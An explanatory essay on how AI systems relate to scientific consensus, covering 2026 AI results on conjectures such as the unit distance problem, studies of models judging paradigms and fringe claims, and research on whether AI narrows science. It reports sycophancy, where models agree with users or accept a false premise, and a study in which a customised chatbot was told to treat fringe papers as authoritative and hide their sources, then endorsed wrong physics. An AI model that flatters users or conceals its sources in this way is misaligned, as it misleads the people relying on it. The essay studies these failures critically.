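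Sawin explains in the commentary that the obvious first attempt at a counterexample fails. A mathematician who replaces the Gaussian integers with another single number system gets Erdős's bound again and will probably conclude that the choice of system doesn't matter. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from systems of limited size and had also thought of using larger ones, but those are hard to reason about and such attempts often fail.

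According to Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, a human discoverer would have had to be a good mathematician who spent serious time on the problem, tried hard to disprove something Erdős kept saying was true, believed that other number systems were worth exploring, and knew enough of the relevant theory to finish. Because of the consensus, few mathematicians tried hard to disprove it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had thought a little about the problem but never considered trying to disprove it. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if somebody had asked it to look for one, but nobody had a reason to ask.

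So the belief survived partly because it determined where people looked, and the model looked elsewhere. Arul Shankar read the model's recorded reasoning and found that most of it consisted of attempts to build a counterexample. This is evidence against the idea that a model must side with the consensus, although the wording of the prompt may have encouraged the search. A model may well give the majority view when asked what experts think and still look for evidence against it when solving a problem.

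A single success doesn't show how often AI systems can do this. OpenAI had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced the one it solved, and Wood points out that the result leaves out the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test. They chose 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty, gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each problem, and required every solution to pass Lean, a program that checks proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four systems solved none.

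### What experts had believed about the other famous problems

Experts were less united about the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns functions that move points according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or shrinks the space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomials can return every point to where it started.

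On July 19, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anyone can check such a counterexample by calculating the Jacobian determinant and finding two points that the function maps to the same place. But the consensus that the conjecture was true had been weak. The conjecture was notorious for failed proofs, and Arno van den Essen, who wrote a book about it, had reported suspicions that it was false when there are many variables. It was more surprising that three variables were enough for a counterexample.

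The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is a similar case. It held that any two corners of a polyhedron, such as a cube or a shape in higher dimensions, are joined by a short route along the edges, meaning one whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (Huiberts, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof in November and that it passed the proof checker Lean. Mathematicians already had reason to be cautious about the conjecture, because Francisco Santos had refuted the original, stronger version in 2010 and nobody had managed to prove the weaker one.

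The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists other refutations announced that summer, including those of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture. However, an old conjecture is not always something experts confidently believe. The word can also mean a plausible guess that gives others something to attack.

Some of the AI results that most surprised experts did not change what they believed to be true. The Riemann hypothesis (RH), which concerns how the prime numbers are spaced, is the conjecture that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Most mathematicians thought it was true, but before 2026 they could barely limit how far from the line a zero might be. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved that no zero lies beyond a fixed boundary between the line and the edge of the region where zeros could occur. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026),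 in *On mass-produced math*, quote Frank Calegari's remark that no one had imagined proving this "without also getting RH". One mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had considered the result "complete science fiction".

Then, on November 20, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the formal version of the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Experts had been wrong about how soon anyone would prove the hypothesis, but most of them already believed it was true, so the most famous AI result of the year confirmed their view.

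### Counterexamples are a minority

After the unit distance result, Gowers wrote that he was relieved it was a disproof, because a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. In August, OpenAI announced ten more results, including the first example of a "non-sofic" group, which group theorists had long sought. Gowers (2026) later concluded, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, that language models can find proofs of difficult statements as well as counterexamples.

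The most systematic count supports this. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the pseudonymous djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then checked which had been resolved. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade.

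The share of counterexamples is almost the same in OpenAI's October release. The company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published solutions or progress on 372 of them. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among these 372, or 21 per cent.

If a bias toward accepted beliefs kept AI systems from challenging them, we might expect the systems to find far fewer counterexamples than people do. AI's share, a fifth, is only slightly below the human share of a quarter, and the difference could easily come from which problems each attempted. But counting counterexamples doesn't show how many beliefs were overturned, because some counterexamples confirm what experts suspected and some proofs surprise them. To measure how often AI results contradict the consensus, someone would need to have asked mathematicians what they expected before the answers were known.

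### Is refuting a belief anything like changing a paradigm?

The mathematical results did not change the rules of mathematics. A proof was valid in 2026 for the same reasons as in 1946, and a sceptic could run it through a proof checker. Kuhn thought scientific revolutions were different, because a new paradigm also changes which problems a field considers worth solving and what it accepts as a solution.

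One of his examples comes from chemistry. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that metals resembled one another because they all contained phlogiston, a substance they thought things released when they burned. Lavoisier's theory of oxygen gave a better account of burning but did not explain why metals are alike. Chemists came to accept it anyway and mostly stopped asking the question. Someone who judged the new theory by the old questions could reasonably have said that it explained less.

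The prize for the unit distance problem shows how deep the difference might be. Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof, so he had said in advance what would settle the problem, and the model supplied it. No one could have offered a similar prize for the best theory of combustion, because supporters of phlogiston and of oxygen disagreed about what a good theory should explain.

The disproof also left much of the subject unchanged. Bloom notes that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with the mathematician Bill Thurston's statement that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems alone. On that view, an AI system could settle hundreds of open problems without changing how mathematicians think. A proof checker can confirm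 that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it doesn't test whether those definitions were worth making.

However, one refutation has changed a field's aims. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to put mathematics on a complete set of axioms and prove that those axioms could never lead to a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no such system can do everything Hilbert wanted. Gödel's proof followed the ordinary rules, and mathematicians could check it line by line. Yet because of it, they gave up Hilbert's programme and asked new questions about what proof and computation can achieve.

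The 2026 results could have effects of this kind as people absorb them. Bloom expects number theorists to look closely at other problems in geometry. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results, they could use them for many new purposes. Roman Sauer, in a reaction collected by Proofs and Prompts, recognised a favourite mathematical trick in the AI solutions to two very different problems.

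Gowers's part of the commentary suggests a way to treat the difference as one of degree. It proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need, with a formula along these lines:

difficulty = 2^k + t

Here k is the length in bits of the shortest sufficient hint, and t is the time the expert would take once given it. The formula includes the first term because an expert without the hint could try every possible hint. There are 1,024 possible hints of ten bits and more than a billion of thirty bits. "Look for a counterexample" seems to be a one-bit hint, because the only alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers adds that it gave more information in this case because it was so unexpected. Someone who thought the conjecture had a 5 per cent chance of being false would gain log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, from learning that it was.

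The arithmetic describes precisely one way a consensus makes discovery harder. But the formula assumes that the expert can recognise a correct proof, so it does not show that faster systems will eventually change a paradigm by finding the very long hint this might need. A chemist in 1780 who tried a billion possible theories would still have had to decide which questions a good theory must answer.

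Gödel's case doesn't remove that difficulty either. The theorem was one step, and people then spent years working out what to give up and what to study instead. AI systems can now plausibly prove a theorem like his, but their record on open problems is very little evidence of whether they could do the work that followed.

### Models that stop reading in 1913

Researchers could test for the rest by training a model only on text from before a scientific revolution, giving it the evidence that troubled scientists at the time, and seeing whether it arrives at the new theory. They have begun to build such models. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. The cutoff falls after Einstein's special theory of relativity but before his general theory, which explains gravity.

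They compared TypewriterLM with other historical models and a small modern one on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 22.9% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.22 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% |
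| GPT-1900 | To 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | To 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | To 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

A model that does barely better than guessing on harder school science questions will not discover general relativity, and its failure would not be evidence about whether language models can change paradigms. The questions may also be unfair to a model that was not trained on modern vocabulary. The model mainly lacks training text. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens, while Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion. Papers from the Royal Society, the only dedicated collection of scientific papers in the set, supplied 0.13 per cent of the total, though many of the books were also about science.

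A success would also be hard to interpret, because scanned books often carry modern notes and catalogue entries that leak later knowledge into the training data. Talkie-1930, for example, can name the American president of 1936. If a model trained on text to 1900 wrote down the equations of relativity, researchers would first have to check its training data for later additions, such as a modern preface.

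Luo and colleagues tested whether the cutoff worked, not whether the models could make discoveries. They measured how poorly each model predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events, using essentially the pretraining loss, but counted per byte of text instead of per token. For the historical models, this loss rose for events after their cutoff dates, while for a modern Llama model it stayed fairly flat. This is useful groundwork, but a new paradigm and a false one would both be expected to produce high loss. A test of scientific judgement has to measure whether a model can identify the better of two competing accounts.

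### Recognising a new framework with the names removed

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tries this on a small scale. The researchers gave a language model two competing explanations and asked which was the "reinterpretation", the one that changes how scientists describe the facts. They used an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

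Three of the five episodes came from the history of science, and the researchers invented the other two as controls. Around 1904, Hendrik Lorentz explained the behaviour of moving bodies by their passage through the ether, and in 1905 Einstein obtained the same formulas without an ether. In the 1980s, Dan Shechtman reported crystals with a symmetry that the textbooks ruled out, while Linus Pauling argued that they were ordinary crystals grown together. In 1998, astronomers found that distant exploding stars were fainter than expected and inferred that the expansion of the universe was speeding up, though grey dust might also have dimmed the light.

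The model saw each episode twelve times under each of three conditions. The first kept the real names and the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. The second replaced every name but kept the statistics, and the third removed both the names and the statistics. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Episode | Real names | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
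| Accelerating universe or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New crystals or intergrown ordinary ones | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that on these episodes the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging it. The relativity episode seems to support this conclusion, because the theory's best-known formula is recognisable even with different letters. Excluding that episode, the model was right in only 17 of 48 trials with names hidden.

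Recall may not fully explain these results, because accuracy on the invented episodes, which had no history to recall, fell from 83 to 25 per cent when the names were removed. Names such as "mass" or "dust" also indicate what a theory is about, so a physicist who saw only arbitrary labels might do badly too. The study had no human comparison group, and the results rest on only five episodes, each repeated twelve times. The study gives reason not to credit a model with judgement just because it sides with Einstein, but it is weak evidence about what larger models can do.

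### Where checking is slow

The choice between Lorentz and Einstein is a hard case because their theories made the same predictions for the experiments of the time. Physicists had to decide whether to keep an ether that nobody could detect. Evidence settles other disputes, but slowly. Shechtman saw the strange crystal pattern in 1982, and Pauling rejected the explanation until his death in 1994. An AI system that had proposed the same idea could not have used a proof checker to show it was right.

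This may be why the empirical sciences offer no obvious equivalent to the unit distance result. AI does seem to speed up discovery where researchers can check a claim quickly. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that most of the additional security flaws disclosed in 2026 in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used programs, are credited to AI. Such a flaw is a previously unnoticed fact that a programmer can often confirm in an afternoon, but finding one seldom changes anyone's theory.

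*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also covers a dispute that is still open. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute this to unseen "dark matter", while a minority propose changing the laws of motion. The researchers used a program that looks for parts of a theory that don't affect its predictions, as the ether didn't affect the predictions of Lorentz's theory. For the galaxy NGC 3198, it found nothing to remove from either account. One account fitted the measurements better than the other, so ordinary statistics could compare them, and the program produced no reinterpretation.

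The same researchers examined eight past cases in which particle physicists formed a new concept. Their framework, which justifies a concept by the measurements it explains, accounted for only two. In four of the others, physicists had no new measurement to explain. For example, they proposed the charm quark because the theory without it predicted that some reactions would be far too common, and experimenters found the quark four years later. The researchers call such cases a main limit on automated discovery in physics, because these concepts start from a theorem and the researchers know of no discovery system that works within a formal theory.

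That limit looks less firm after a year in which AI systems proved many theorems. A model that could settle the Riemann hypothesis might also find that a physical theory contradicts itself unless some new particle exists. Confirming that the particle exists would still require an experiment, and the Higgs boson was confirmed 48 years after it was predicted.

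## How do models treat dissent and competing schools of thought?

Experts can disagree about a question for decades while they wait for decisive evidence. Someone who asks a model about it in the meantime needs a fair account of the disagreement, and what counts as fair depends on the kind of dissent.

Nearly all experts reject fringe claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. A good answer about such a claim explains plainly that it is wrong and gives the evidence against it, but still describes the claim accurately. A user who wants to test the claim should get help designing a sound test.

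A respectable minority view is one that most experts in a field think is probably wrong but worth arguing with, such as the proposal to change the laws of motion instead of accepting dark matter. A good answer to a question about that proposal includes the view most astronomers hold, then the minority's best arguments and the observations that could settle the matter.

A field with rival schools may have no majority view to report. Some sociologists, for example, look for measurable regularities in society, while others interpret what actions mean to the people involved, and the two groups disagree about what makes a study good. A good answer evaluates each school's work by standards its members would accept, or makes clear whose standards it uses.

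### ChatGPT as a partisan reviewer

If universities use language models to score research and the models favour one school of thought, rival schools could suffer. In *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025) tested whether instructions could make ChatGPT take sides in sociology.

The researchers asked ChatGPT 5 for pairs of schools whose followers would consider each other's work worthless. It listed eight pairs, including positivism and postmodernism, and Marxist sociology and Pierre Bourdieu's cultural sociology. The researchers collected up to 100 recent articles from each school, 1,490 in all. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then scored each article from its title and abstract, using the guidelines and four-star scale of the UK's national research assessment.

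The model scored every article under five different instructions:

- neutrally
- as a follower of the article's own school
- as a follower of that school who also opposed its rival
- as a follower of the rival school
- as a follower of the rival school who also opposed the article's school

The model tended to give nearly everything three stars, so the researchers ran each instruction five times and averaged the scores to detect smaller differences.

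Under the neutral instruction, the two schools in most pairs scored about the same. When the model was told to follow an article's own school, it scored the article only slightly higher than this baseline. Following the rival school lowered the score, and open opposition lowered it most, producing the lowest average for 14 of the 16 schools.

Some of the drop in scores may have had little to do with paradigms. When the researchers told the model to oppose the rival school, it also gave lower scores to articles from its own side, so an instruction to oppose anything may have made it harsher overall. Mislabelled articles are another possible cause. Thelwall classified 200 of the articles without seeing their labels, and placed only 66 per cent in the school that ChatGPT's search terms had assigned them to.

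A second study fixed much of this. It used five better-defined pairs of schools and 3,940 articles, and in a similar check 87 per cent of the labels were right. The instructions told the model that it held a certain belief, for example that science can objectively measure social facts, and no longer named a school or mentioned opposition. The partisan version added that the model attached less value to the other school's belief. Seven of the ten schools still received their lowest average score when the model was given the partisan version of the rival belief. Interpretive research lost the most, when the model took the positivist side. Marxist sociology and materialist feminism scored no lower under the rival belief than under their own.

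So a model told to adopt one paradigm usually marks the other down. Thelwall and colleagues point out that this shows a prompt can create a bias, not that ChatGPT already had one. A human reviewer told to play a positivist would probably do the same. But an institution could give such an instruction by accident. If a funder's prompt describes good research as measuring social regularities, the model may mark down interpretive work. Interpretive researchers would have trouble finding out why, because Thelwall and colleagues found no written assessment that gave an article's school as the reason for a low score.

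The similar scores under the neutral instruction are mildly reassuring. However, a small bias might not show up when the model gives most articles three stars, and nobody compared its scores with those of sociologists from both schools. Thelwall and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that a school whose members often criticise their rivals online could gain an advantage as models learn from the criticism.

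### How physicists recognise a fringe paper

Scientists seldom read fringe papers, so they seldom refute them. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, sent several of them a physics professor's paper attacking the standard type of detector. One recipient called it "professionally done", but they all recognised it as fringe and chose not to study it further.

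Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, list the physicists' reasons. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, who had few accomplishments, and the journal's authors mostly cited one another. The paper they were judging also read like a typical "cranky anti-relativity paper". Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking with other experts. They call this tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words. Language models learn from writing and don't have access to those conversations.

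One of their examples shows that written sources can leave out crucial details. Early builders of a pulsed carbon dioxide laser worked from circuit diagrams and naturally set its heavy capacitor on the bench, but the laser failed. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the connecting wire short. Scientists only later understood and described why the short wire mattered. A model with only the diagrams could easily have given the wrong advice.

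The argument is less convincing for fringe papers. Many of the physicists' reasons concern the reputation of the author and the journal, which a model with a search tool could look up. Their method is also conservative, since it would have screened out a correct paper by an unknown author in an obscure journal. One physicist acknowledged the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". Collins and Thorne reply that a purely statistical filter would exclude every radical idea from the start, whereas physicists sometimes consider one. Their example is Joseph Weber's claim that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed. But Weber had already earned the field's respect, so his case is weak evidence that physicists would consider a radical idea from an outsider.

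When experts have rejected a claim in print, a model can learn this without access to their private conversations. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked nearly 20 models whether vaccines cause autism. All answered no, and most mentioned the discredited 1998 study that started the myth. Collins and Thorne plan to repeat the question to see whether political pressure or a wave of new papers changes the answers.

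### When a familiar answer hides the question

Models can also give the accepted answer to a well-known problem even after someone has changed the problem, because people have written about the standard version so often. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing.

Collins and Thorne's test used the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to B, which has a two-in-three chance of holding the car. Collins and Thorne changed the setting to after an apocalypse, and they asked whether the contestant should still switch.

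All 20 models tested said yes. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but only to say that it didn't change the logic. All ten people who answered the same question raised the possibility that a survivor might prefer the goat because it gives milk and needs no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a two-in-three chance of holding one.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. Collins and Thorne discarded four of the 14 human replies, including two that gave no explanation. A person asked about goats and the apocalypse may also well suspect a trick. Collins and Thorne expected later models to pass once people had discussed the new puzzle online, so a pass today could reflect either better reasoning or exposure to that discussion.

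Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail as soon as a question goes beyond what people have written about. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. They make an exception for "hypernormal" science, in which researchers agree so completely on assumptions and methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics with a proof checker might qualify, but the exception would then cover some of the most surprising results of 2026.

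Overshadowing could still affect how a model treats a revised theory. If a physicist revives a refuted theory but changes the assumption that made it fail, a model might respond with the familiar objections to the original. Neither the goat puzzle nor the similar riddles that Collins and Thorne describe tested this on a real scientific argument. A user can guard against this error by asking which objections still apply to the new version.

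### Ten papers and a set of instructions

A model can also produce fluent arguments for fringe views. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) made two customised versions of ChatGPT 5.1. They gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online archive of work mostly outside the scientific mainstream. One set was about gravitational waves and the other was about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure this constant but have no accepted way to derive it.

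The researchers instructed the model, without retraining it, to treat the ten papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Two physicists on the team chose the papers, set the questions and marked the answers out of ten.

On the six questions about gravitational waves, the standard ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the altered version 1.4. The physicists asked whether a closed formula gives the fine-structure constant. The standard version's answer that there is no valid one got marks of 7 and 8, while the altered version's answer that there are several got two zeros.

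One of its longer answers shows how persuasive such a system could be. The system wrote that "across the literature" the constant follows from a deeper law, then summarised the papers' derivations, which used sphere packing, the golden ratio, chaos theory and knots in spacetime. The answer presented these rival explanations of one number as agreement. It also listed the knot theory's prediction as support, although that prediction is wrong. The theory predicts about 136.85 for the inverse of the constant, which physicists have measured as 137.036, with an uncertainty smaller than one part in a billion.

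The study did not test the papers without the instructions, so it does not show whether an ordinary user who uploads a fringe paper would get a similar endorsement. The setup took little work, about ten hours per topic to choose the papers and a few more to write the instructions. A new user would see no sign of the papers or the instructions, and the team members who weren't physicists could not have spotted the errors without help.

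Models can therefore rely too much on familiar answers and also be swayed too easily by what someone gives them. A small change to a famous puzzle may have little effect on a model trained on thousands of pages about the original, while ten papers and an instruction to believe them can reverse its answer. The outcome doesn't depend on good evidence in either case. A model can probably write a polished argument for a dissenter's unorthodox theory, but the polish isn't evidence that the theory is right.

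### Agreeing with the user

A model may also agree with its user instead of the prevailing view in the field. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It can arise in post-training, because people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

The earlier formula for training on ratings, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results, shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a model gives the majority view 90 per cent of the time and the minority view 10 per cent, and raters add a bonus of 3β for agreement with the user. Since exp(3) is about 20, a user who favours the minority view will hear it 69 per cent of the time, and a user who favours the majority view will hear it 99.4 per cent of the time. Two people on opposite sides of a dispute would both usually be told they were right.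 The 3β figure is invented, and the real bonus surely varies between models.

Developers know about this problem, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering. Collins and colleagues found something similar within a single request when they asked a group of models to write up an imaginary discovery, a neutron star of ten solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two models pointed this out. None mentioned that LIGO, the observatory that had supposedly made the discovery, could not have detected such a massive system. The models that didn't question the neutron star's mass may have been going along with the user or may have missed the error. The researchers could have tested which explanation was right by asking each model, in a fresh conversation, how heavy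 a neutron star can be.

Sycophancy looks like support for unorthodox research but does little to help it. A person with a new theory needs to know where it is weakest, and neither praise nor a repetition of the textbook view helps with that. Efforts to reduce flattery may also go too far. This could be one reason Robbins found the newest models so quick to object, though this is a guess.

### Agents that keep to their first idea

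A model that treats dissent fairly must also change its answer when the evidence changes. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined whether research agents do this. The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas. In one task, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding chemicals, testing flame colours and watching for solids to form. The sample was limited, so a wasteful experiment left less of it for later tests.

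The researchers then analysed the agents' written reasoning in a sample of these runs (619, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step by type, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief. Its labels closely matched those of human experts on a small subset.

| Pattern in the agent's reasoning | Share of runs |
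|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| Made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after evidence against it | 26% |
| Supported one hypothesis with several independent tests | 7% |

N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that even with clear evidence against a line of investigation, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". The software around the model accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4 per cent for the model's reasoning ability. Even parts of earlier successful runs did not help much on the harder problems unless they included nearly the whole solution.

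The 26 per cent figure is a share of all runs, including any in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and needed no revision, so it does not measure how often agents responded to contrary evidence. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine procedures, where an unused reading may do no harm (82 per cent of runs, against 60 per cent in hypothesis-driven tasks). The researchers did not test human chemists on the same tasks. Even so, agents that ignored evidence in 60 per cent of hypothesis-driven runs are a poor guide to open questions.

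An agent may keep whatever hypothesis it starts with, so this tendency does not always favour the consensus. It usually will, however, if agents usually start with the standard explanation.

Newer models can handle evidence much better, at least when the problem is well defined. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested them against Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing one's mind:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false)

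A model might give a minority hypothesis a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. If four independent experiments then each produce a result that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or a 64 per cent chance. Reasoners who start from the consensus can therefore leave it quite quickly if the evidence is good and they update correctly.

Models broke this rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities when the problem determined them, and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. This is strong evidence that they can update correctly. In a laboratory, though, someone must first judge how likely a strange result would be under each theory, and supporters of rival theories often disagree about that.

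An agent may also be able to revise its beliefs but not do so unless prompted. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence and then to more hypotheses, without ever stating a belief and revising it. When a protocol required it to record its confidence in each hypothesis, it tied every change in confidence to specific evidence. Such a record lets a scientist see why the agent dropped an unorthodox idea, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent was right to drop it.

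### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Two of these values, honesty and human agency, matter most for contested questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the resulting approach as warning users who are making a mistake but leaving the decision to them.

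The February 2025 version of the Model Spec introduced more specific rules, which Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Models should take an objective point of view and be able to present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. OpenAI added in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", provided the model isn't causing significant harm. The Decoder reported that the company also wanted models to act as "a firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise. An August 2026 update, recorded in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, like the one in the neutron-star request. Mowshowitz finds the October version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

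OpenAI set its rules about objectivity and range of opinion at "user level", so users can explicitly override them. This helps someone who wants the best case for an unpopular theory. But a model could also score articles as a partisan positivist, if instructed to, without breaking OpenAI's rules.

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Claude should also be able to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people will not like it.

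These documents state the companies' aims, and practice lags behind them. OpenAI said in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

Even a model that followed the rules perfectly would have to classify a question as settled or open. When Shechtman first saw the strange crystal pattern, the evidence for the textbook view looked clear, so a model that described clear evidence plainly would probably have labeled the pattern a mistake. A better answer would also have included the measurements that could prove the textbooks wrong.

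## Has research become narrower since scientists took up AI?

A model's bias toward familiar ideas affects science only if it changes what scientists study. Several teams have looked for this change in published papers, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One team found that papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. Another found that scientists who write with AI cite more varied work, and a third found that most fields are about as varied as they were before ChatGPT. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams defined AI use and breadth differently.

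### Papers that use AI cover less ground

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in January 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics, where many people develop AI, because they wanted to study scientists who use it.

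The researchers trained BERT, an early and fairly small language model, to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. Experts then labelled 1,320 papers by hand to check its accuracy. BERT's F1 score, which combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of AI papers it found, was 0.875 out of 1. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders after an average of 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't.

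Much of this advantage probably comes from differences between the scientists who adopt AI and those who do not. Hao and colleagues also compared 11,019 scientists who adopted AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar citation counts up to then but never adopted it. By the tenth year, the adopters received 24 per cent more citations a year and published 10 per cent more papers. These gaps are far smaller than those in the raw figures, and part of what remains may be due to the adopters' greater ambition or better-equipped laboratories.

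The researchers reported that, taken together, papers that used AI covered a range of topics 4.63 per cent narrower than that of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

### How to measure the breadth of a field

Nobody has a list of all possible research topics, so researchers estimate a field's breadth from how much its papers differ. Hao and colleagues used a model trained on scientific literature to turn each paper into an embedding of 768 numbers. In each discipline they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, averaged each group's embeddings to find its centre, and calculated

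knowledge extent = distance from the centre to the farthest paper in the sample

They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the medians. The samples had to be the same size because a larger one is more likely to include an unusual paper.

The range of topics was 4.63 per cent smaller among AI papers than among other papers. The researchers write in the abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range, but the figure doesn't measure a fall over time. It also depends on the single farthest paper in each sample, so a thousand papers on two topics could score as high as a thousand papers on 500 topics. The researchers therefore also calculated entropy, which reflects how evenly papers are spread, and AI papers scored lower on that too.

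Science as a whole can remain as broad as before even if the papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics. In a field of 1,000 scientists, with ten on each of 100 topics, ten scientists from different topics could take up AI and all move to the same popular topic. Their papers would then cover only one topic, but their former colleagues would still cover the other 99. If 900 scientists moved, many topics would probably lose everyone. The effect on a field depends on how many people use AI and what they would have studied without it.

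Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, examined 227 million works from 1960 to 2024 and used a language model to separate papers that used AI from those that only mentioned it. Very few scientists used AI for most of that period, but its use then grew quickly. By 2024, between 3 and 11 per cent of papers that reported a method had used AI, depending on the domain. AI papers were also more concentrated by topic. In most fields, the five most common topics had a share of AI papers about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers.

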